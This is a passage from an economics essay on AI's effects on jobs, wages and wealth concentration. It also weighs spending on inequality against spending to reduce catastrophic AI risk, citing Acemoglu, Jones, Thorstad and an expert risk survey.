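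Both results could be accurate. Ramp measured firms' spending on AI, and fast-growing firms tend to spend more on everything. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum identified adopters by their job ads for people to build AI into the business, which may select firms that are reorganizing work. Neither method measures what the same firm would have done without AI.

### Pay within the same job

AI can also change the productivity gap between workers in the same job. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) summarizes a large study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity much more for novices and less skilled workers than for experienced ones. The researchers thought the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. For example, if the assistant raised a beginner's output from 10 solved problems a day to 13 and a veteran's from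 20 to 20.5, the beginner would go from half as productive as the veteran to almost two thirds as productive.

More equal output does not necessarily lead to more equal pay. Once beginners can do two thirds as much work as a veteran, an employer might raise their wages, hire more of them, or decide it needs fewer staff. If it hires fewer beginners, the people still on the payroll may look more equal, but that comparison leaves out the people it turned away.

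Across whole occupations, the evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but their records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most to highly paid staff. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* links exposure to about 3 percent higher real hourly earnings for workers aged 30 to 49, with no clear change for those under 30, which would widen the gap between generations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to government employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Lambert and Schindler.

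For now, AI seems to have changed who gets hired more than what employers pay the people they hire.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Daron Acemoglu multiplies a few numbers to estimate that AI will raise productivity by only 0.55 percent in ten years. He starts with the roughly 20 percent of tasks in the American economy that AI could affect. He then assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of those within a decade, or almost 5 percent of all tasks.

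To estimate the saving on each task, he averages two experiments, one of them the customer-support study, and gets about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent. A 15 percent saving on almost 5 percent of the economy lets the whole economy produce about 0.7 percent more with the same resources. He lowers this figure to 0.55 percent because the experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. Total output would grow by more, around 1 percent, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

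The result depends heavily on how much companies automate and how much they save:

| Share of tasks automated | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |

Newer data on adoption suggest that the first row is too low, though they don't show by how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys showing that almost half of American workers use AI, and one test in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks. The median firm's monthly AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. But a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user even if her employer saves almost nothing.

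Even the last row is only about 0.6 percent a year. For the figure to be much higher, AI would have to do something the calculation leaves out, such as speeding up scientific research or creating new products.

A small productivity gain would be bad for workers who lose their jobs. If a company replaces $100 of labour with an AI system that costs $89, the worker loses $100 and everybody else together gains $11. If the system costs $20, the worker still loses $100, but everybody else gains $80, and a government could tax part of that to help her. Acemoglu's pessimism about productivity therefore makes his worries about inequality more serious.

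### Fortunes on paper

The largest visible gains from AI have gone to people who own shares in AI companies. Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic, for example, gained about $7 billion between the share offering and the first trade. That gain came from investors' guesses about future profits, not from anyone's wages, and it will give Amodei money to spend only if he sells shares, borrows against them or receives dividends.

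A share price is partly a forecast, so expected automation can make wealth more unequal today, even if that automation is ten years away or never happens. Founders' fortunes could also shrink as fast as the American government's Intel stake did after its peak. Most income statistics leave out gains on unsold shares, so they would miss much of the rise or fall.

Wealth was concentrated long before the AI boom. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, published in December 2025, the richest tenth of the world's adults own about three quarters of all personal wealth and the poorer half own about 2 percent. In the United States, Federal Reserve data show that the richest tenth of households hold close to nine tenths of household-owned shares. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of those shares, and the gains were split in proportion to current ownership, about $9 trillion would go to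 that tenth.

AI also does not explain every rise in the stock market. If AI companies' shares rose 40 percent in a year when other shares rose 10 percent, crediting AI with the extra 30 points could overstate its effect, because a chip maker may also have sold more chips for games and cars. It could also understate the effect, because the other shares include electricity companies and builders that profit from data centres.

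Labour's share of national income is a better test of whether AI has moved money from workers to owners, and so far any effect must be fairly small. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Even if all of that had come out of American wages, labour's share would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Customers may save more in wages than they pay for AI, but even if they saved $5 for each $1 spent, Anthropic's sales would have lowered labour's share by only about one point. Other AI companies would add to this. Labour's share had already fallen by several points in the 2000s, before large language models existed.

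### Gaps between countries

Rich countries have more of the office work that AI can do. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. Poorer countries may lose fewer jobs at first, but they also have less to gain, and most of them have few data centres and no frontier developer to tax. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could make poorer countries fall behind again after decades of catching up. That is a forecast, and today's income gaps between countries are mostly much older than AI.

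AI's effect on jobs may first cross borders through online freelancing, where a translator in Nairobi can lose a client in New York without appearing in any American statistic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one freelance platform on which writing jobs fell 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose 24 percent. A poor country with many translators and few programmers would lose more than it gained from these changes.

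### Signs of a turn

The large numbers in this debate are still predictions. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, while Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now, as Fairlie and Wu note. The three economists NPR interviewed disagreed about AI's present effect on graduates but agreed that a major shift in employment was under way.

Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2027 will be an early test of AI's effect on graduate jobs. Fairlie and Wu think that 2026 may have been the first year enough firms used AI for an effect to show, and that later graduates could be hit harder. A rate well above 7.8 percent would be worrying, particularly if unemployment had risen less among graduates in their thirties and forties or young people without degrees. If unemployment rose about equally for everyone, an ordinary recession would be the more likely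 cause.

The clearest warning in the payroll data would be firms dismissing experienced workers, such as 45-year-olds, in jobs exposed to AI while keeping those in other jobs. Remote work would not explain this well, because it gives employers a reason to prefer experienced workers to beginners. Falling pay for people who stay in exposed jobs would be another bad sign, since employers usually find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages.

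If productivity grew fast across the economy while labour's share of income fell, that would suggest that machines were doing more of the work and owners were keeping the proceeds, though either change alone could have other causes. Tax records of share sales by founders and early investors would help to show how much of the new wealth they had turned into cash.

Detailed data on AI adoption in the workplace are now the priority, according to University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*. With such data, researchers could compare firms that had been growing at the same rate and had the same remote-work policy but bought AI systems at different times. If junior hiring fell at each firm shortly after it bought AI, AI would be the most likely cause.

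## How to weigh inequality now against a chance of catastrophe

Someone who accepts that AI's effect on jobs is still modest and disputed, and that the catastrophe some researchers fear has never happened, still has to decide which problems to address first. The priority claim is that inequality and abuse of economic power deserve attention before catastrophic AI risk.

A country can work on both inequality and the risk of an AI catastrophe, though people often argue as if it had to choose one and drop the other. Its priorities should depend on how much good the next dollar, hearing or inspector would do on each problem. For example, a town with ten fire engines and no nurse should probably hire a nurse next, even though a fire could destroy the town and a nurse couldn't stop it.

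### What the next dollar does

The value of spending more to prevent a possible disaster is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose $1 billion would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. That would save 1,000 lives on average. A vaccination programme that costs the same and is certain to save 2,000 lives would be the better choice, even though the disaster would kill far more people than the disease. Poverty is already here, so a government doesn't have to estimate its probability, but it still has to estimate how much a given programme would reduce it.

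The answer also depends on what governments already spend on each problem. They usually fund the most useful projects first, so additional money tends to achieve less. Rich countries spend trillions of dollars a year on pensions, health care and benefits, and very little on preventing an AI catastrophe. That is a reason to expect that some good safety projects are still unfunded, although spending could also be low because nobody knows what would work.

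When two harms look equally bad, it makes sense to prevent the permanent one first, whether that is extinction or a concentration of power that blocks any later tax on the rich. A government can correct some other mistakes later. For example, if it taxes the rich too lightly this year, it can tax them more next year, though a child who went hungry in the meantime may never fully recover.

Finally, totals hide who gets hurt. A loss of $1,000 is an annoyance to a surgeon and may cost a cleaner her flat.

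### A gift or a safety programme

Suppose a government raises $100 billion from people who earn $1 million each. It can give the money to people who earn $20,000, or spend it on preventing an AI catastrophe. To compare the two, it needs a common unit. Economists often assume that a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, so a dollar matters half as much to someone who earns twice as much. A dollar for someone on $20,000 is then worth as much as $4 for someone on $80,000, and the whole gift is worth about $400 billion to people at that middle income. (The exact figure is a little lower, because the recipients get richer as the money arrives. If 50 million people received $2,000 each, it would be about $380 billion.)

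American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. To match the gift, the safety programme would have to cut the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 8,500, or 0.012 percentage points.

How hard it would be for the programme to match the gift depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of everyone's death is 10 percent, the programme has to remove 1/850 of that risk. If the chance is 1 percent, it has to remove 1/85. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, even removing it completely would be worth less than the gift. So the truth claim is relevant to the priority claim, though neither settles the other.

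Other assumptions matter as well:

| Change to the example | Value of the gift | Cut in risk needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $400 billion | 1 in 8,500 |
| Half the gift is lost to administration and higher rents | $200 billion | 1 in 17,000 |
| A dollar's value falls with the square of income | $1.6 trillion | 1 in 2,125 |
| A life is worth $5 million | $400 billion | 1 in 4,250 |
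| The disaster kills one person in 100 | $400 billion | 1 in 85 |
| The gift goes to people abroad who earn $1,000, and all 8 billion lives count | $8 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

Counting foreigners as equals hardly changes the result, because it adds lives to protect but also much poorer people to help. The size of the disaster matters far more. The programme would have to cut the risk of a disaster that kills one person in 100 by 100 times as much as the risk of one that kills everyone, although smaller disasters may also be more likely and easier to prevent.

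The government could also leave the money with the people it would tax. By the same rule, a dollar is worth only 8 cents to someone earning $1 million, so taking $100 billion from such people is equivalent to a loss of $8 billion. The safety programme would be worth that much if it cut the risk by just 1 in 425,000. Both uses could easily be better than no tax, and if so, the government should consider raising $200 billion and paying for both. It could not keep raising more indefinitely, because higher taxes may discourage investment and the number of people who earn $1 million is limited.

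### Jones's estimate

The example does not include an estimate of how much safety $100 billion would buy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus killed about 0.3 percent of the people at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

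He then imagines a typical person who can give up some income each year for a decade to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of it. If *z* is the total amount spent, measured in years of GDP, his formula for the remaining risk can be written as:

remaining risk = r × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − e)^z]

Here *r* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *m* is the share of it that money can remove, and *e* is the fraction of that share that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets *r* at 1 percent and both *m* and *e* at one half. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, or to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

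Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

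However, the baseline seems too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs a person 1.58 years' income and lowers her risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values her remaining life ten years from now at roughly 120 times a year's income, so the protection is worth about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of what she would pay. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's.

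If we count the full cost, the formula gives an optimal spend of zero at a 1 percent risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at about 2.4 percent risk and reaches 15.8 percent of GDP only at a risk of 10 percent. The optimal spend would also be zero in more of the simulations. A 10 percent risk is the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, though the survey question was broader and had no deadline.

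Jones's formula also gives the number missing from the gift example, which is how much the spending would reduce the risk. In an economy of $31 trillion, the first $100 billion would cut a 1 percent risk by about 1 in 90,000. That is roughly a tenth of the cut needed for the safety programme to match the gift, but almost five times the cut needed to justify taking the money from people on $1 million. If the risk is 10 percent, the cut is about 1 in 9,000, and the programme and the gift are worth nearly the same.

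A programme that isn't worth its cost to an average taxpayer can still be worth it when the rich pay. Jones's model cannot show this because everyone in it has the same income.

The least certain number is *e*, since nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Jones's formula also makes the first billion dollars barely more useful than the hundredth billion. If a few cheap projects, such as better isolation for AI agents under test, would remove much of the danger, the first billion could reduce risk far more than he assumes and the next hundred billion far less. Some of the most effective measures may also cost governments little. If a law made companies wait for test results, the government would pay mostly for inspectors' salaries, though companies and their customers would bear the cost of the delay.

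### Tiny probabilities and future people

Jones's main results count only people alive today. Some philosophers argue for counting everyone who might ever live, which gives much larger numbers. They conclude that making extinction slightly less likely could matter far more than tackling poverty, inequality or racial injustice, according to *Summary*, Harris's digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. If 10^16 people could live in the future, for example, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction would save 10,000 lives on average. No experiment could detect such a small cut, so anyone could claim that their favorite project had achieved it.

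In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that calculations of the value of preventing extinction often contain three errors, and that correcting all three could make the estimated value far smaller.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in our own time with the total risk over all time. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction each century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11 percent. If people today removed this century's risk completely, that chance would rise to only 13 percent, because the risk in the other nine would remain. Anyone who assumes that today's donors can greatly reduce the total risk is including work that many later generations would have to do.

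Another error is to ignore the other dangers humanity would face after surviving this one. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, provided it survives this one. If the risk is 1 percent, it can expect to last 100. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds five years on average at the higher risk and 100 years at the lower. Thorstad concludes in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to regard preventing extinction as overwhelmingly important.

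They can reply that the danger is high now but will fall once people learn to control AI and other new technologies, so surviving this century would lead to a long and fairly safe future. This idea, known as the time of perils, preserves much of the argument, but it requires confidence about future centuries, and Thorstad thinks there is good reason to doubt it.

The last error is to assume that the population will stay constant. If 8 billion people live in each of the next ten centuries, the total is 80 billion, but it falls to 16 billion if the number halves every century because families have fewer children.

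*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that people who care about the far future can make their case without relying on tiny probabilities, because nobody knows enough to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive for a very long time. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also raises the expected length of the future. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent a year, humanity can expect to last either 1,000 or 10,000 years, an average of 5,500. Averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800 years. Most of the 5,500-year average comes from the optimistic estimate, even though it is no more likely to be right.

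Thorstad's objections are persuasive against the claim that the far future settles every question of priority. They are much weaker against a calculation like the one with the gift, which gave no weight to future people. As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on catastrophic risks without special concern for the distant future.

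Giving future people a little weight is a reasonable middle course. In one version of his model, Jones adds a single future generation the size of today's population, which raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Both figures are too high because of the missing cost, but including future people still triples the benefit. Reducing inequality now could also help future people, because if AI allows a few families to keep most of the world's wealth for centuries, everyone born poor in that time will be worse off.

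### What 272 experts ranked

Neither calculation covers the whole range of harms from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess 24 of these harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

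The experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies continue as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

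| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Inequality and unemployment were a separate category, which was not among the five most severe risks. But its chance of catastrophe was 11 percent with precautions, higher than the 9 percent for AI acting against human goals. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent picked concentrated power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

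Like the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, these experts worry about economic power as well as loss of control over AI. But their ratings are weak evidence that inequality is as dangerous as loss of control, because the threshold for a catastrophe puts very different losses, up to extinction, in the same category. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss qualifies, yet at $10 million per life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, 100 times as much. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would qualify as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

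The order is also less certain than it looks. The average severity scores of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The margin of error for concentrated power runs from about 12 to 25 percent, and for dangerous capabilities from 17 to 26 percent, so the two could easily change places. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the figures should not be added up, because one event could fall under several categories.

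Some of the experts volunteered, so they may not be representative of specialists in general. The experts are not trained forecasters, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. For setting priorities, the biggest gap is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The ratings therefore help to show how worried specialists are about each problem, but not where more money would do the most good.

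### When the poor bear both harms

The experts also judged that AI's users and the wider public were most vulnerable to these risks, and that governments and the companies that build general-purpose AI had the main responsibility for dealing with them. Egalitarians can use this to argue that the choice between poverty and catastrophe is a false one, because both harm the same people.

There is a good case that disasters short of extinction would hurt the poor more than the rich. If a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity for a month, a rich family can drive to its second home, while a poor one may run out of food and medicine. Preventing the attack would help the poor family more, so it is partly a policy for equality. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but the poor would have had less say in taking the risk and made less money from it.

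Poor people may still prefer the gift to the safety programme. Suppose someone who earns $20,000 would pay a quarter as much as someone who earns $80,000 for protection from a small risk of death, because she has less to spend. A cut in risk of 1 in 8,500 is then worth about $300 to her, while the gift gives her $2,000. She would prefer the programme only if it cut her risk by more than 1 in 1,250. The two are worth the same to the country as a whole, but the programme's benefits are spread across everyone, while the gift goes only to the poor.

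A poor person will pay less for safety because she has less money, and a government should not conclude that her life is worth less. American agencies generally use one value of life for rich and poor for this reason. But a government that claims to protect the poor from AI should ask them what they want, and should not make them pay for safety through higher prices or cuts to their benefits.

### Policies that serve both aims

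People can support the same policy for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreement, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that this could work for AI policy, at a time when researchers concerned with near-term and long-term harms often seemed to be in separate camps. For instance, a union might want companies to report serious AI failures because faulty software gets workers dismissed, and a safety researcher might want the same reports because they could show early signs of loss of control.

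This works best for policies that help with both problems, and less well when one aim gets in the way of the other:

| Policy | Catastrophic risk | Inequality and economic power | Where the aims can conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Lower, except for harms too large to pay for | Victims receive compensation | Rarely |
| Audits | Lower, if someone acts on the findings | Lower, if auditors also check for unfair treatment | Fixed costs can protect large companies |
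| Tax on AI profits | Little direct effect | Lower | Mainly over how to spend the money |
| Public ownership stakes | Could rise | Lower, if citizens get the returns | The public profits from faster development |
| Antitrust | Could rise or fall | Lower | More competitors can mean a faster race |
| Pause | Lower, if rivals also stop | Mixed | Existing companies keep their position |

Liability is the easiest policy to agree on, because having to compensate victims also gives companies a reason to be careful. The main difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Requiring insurance by law would reduce this problem. An insurer that charged a careless developer $200 million a year and a careful one $50 million would reward caution before anything went wrong. But no insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions of people.

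Audits can serve both aims at low extra cost, since inspectors who already have access to a company's systems can test whether its agents stay within their limits and whether its hiring software rejects older applicants. The agreement would be harder to maintain when the agency had to divide its staff. If it had 100 inspectors, the union and the safety researcher would have to argue over who got the next one, and the decision would again depend on their reasons for wanting audits.

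The choice of what to tax matters as much as the rate. Suppose an AI company can earn $10 billion by developing a model hastily or $8 billion by doing it carefully. A 25 percent tax on profit would leave it with $7.5 billion or $6 billion, so it would still choose the hasty plan. Now suppose the hasty plan needs $20 billion of chips and the careful plan needs $10 billion. A 30 percent tax on chips would cut the hasty plan's profit to $4 billion and the careful plan's to $5 billion, making the careful plan more profitable. Jones raises the possibility of such a tax to fund safety research. It could also fund benefits for displaced workers, but it would raise costs for hospitals and universities that use the same chips, unless the law exempted them.

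Public stakes in AI companies would spread the gains from AI, but could make citizens less willing to slow it down. If every household received $1,000 a year from a public fund of AI shares, and a pause in AI development would halve that payment, a politician who proposed the pause would be asking each household to give up $500 a year. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market would weaken the incentive to oppose a pause, but would also give citizens less of the income from AI.

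Antitrust policy creates the clearest conflict. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend three of those months on safety tests and stay in front. If a court split it into two equal companies, either one could fall behind the other by spending three months on tests. But much antitrust work has no such effect. Stopping a cloud company from overcharging its business customers, for example, would reduce its economic rent without creating another competing AI developer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recommends competition policy and labour protections alongside technical safeguards.

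A pause most benefits people who fear catastrophe, but it also delays whatever good AI would do. Jones found in earlier work that if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes, people might reasonably accept quite a large risk to get that benefit. Suppose new medicines developed with AI would save 100,000 American lives a year. A one-year pause would lead to 100,000 more deaths, so counting only lives, it would be worth it only if it cut the chance of everyone's death by more than 1 in 3,400.

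A pause would give workers time to retrain and to bargain over how employers use AI. If existing companies raised their prices while the pause kept newcomers out, a temporary tax on the extra profit would return some of that money to the public. The tax would also give those companies less reason to want the pause to last longer than safety required.
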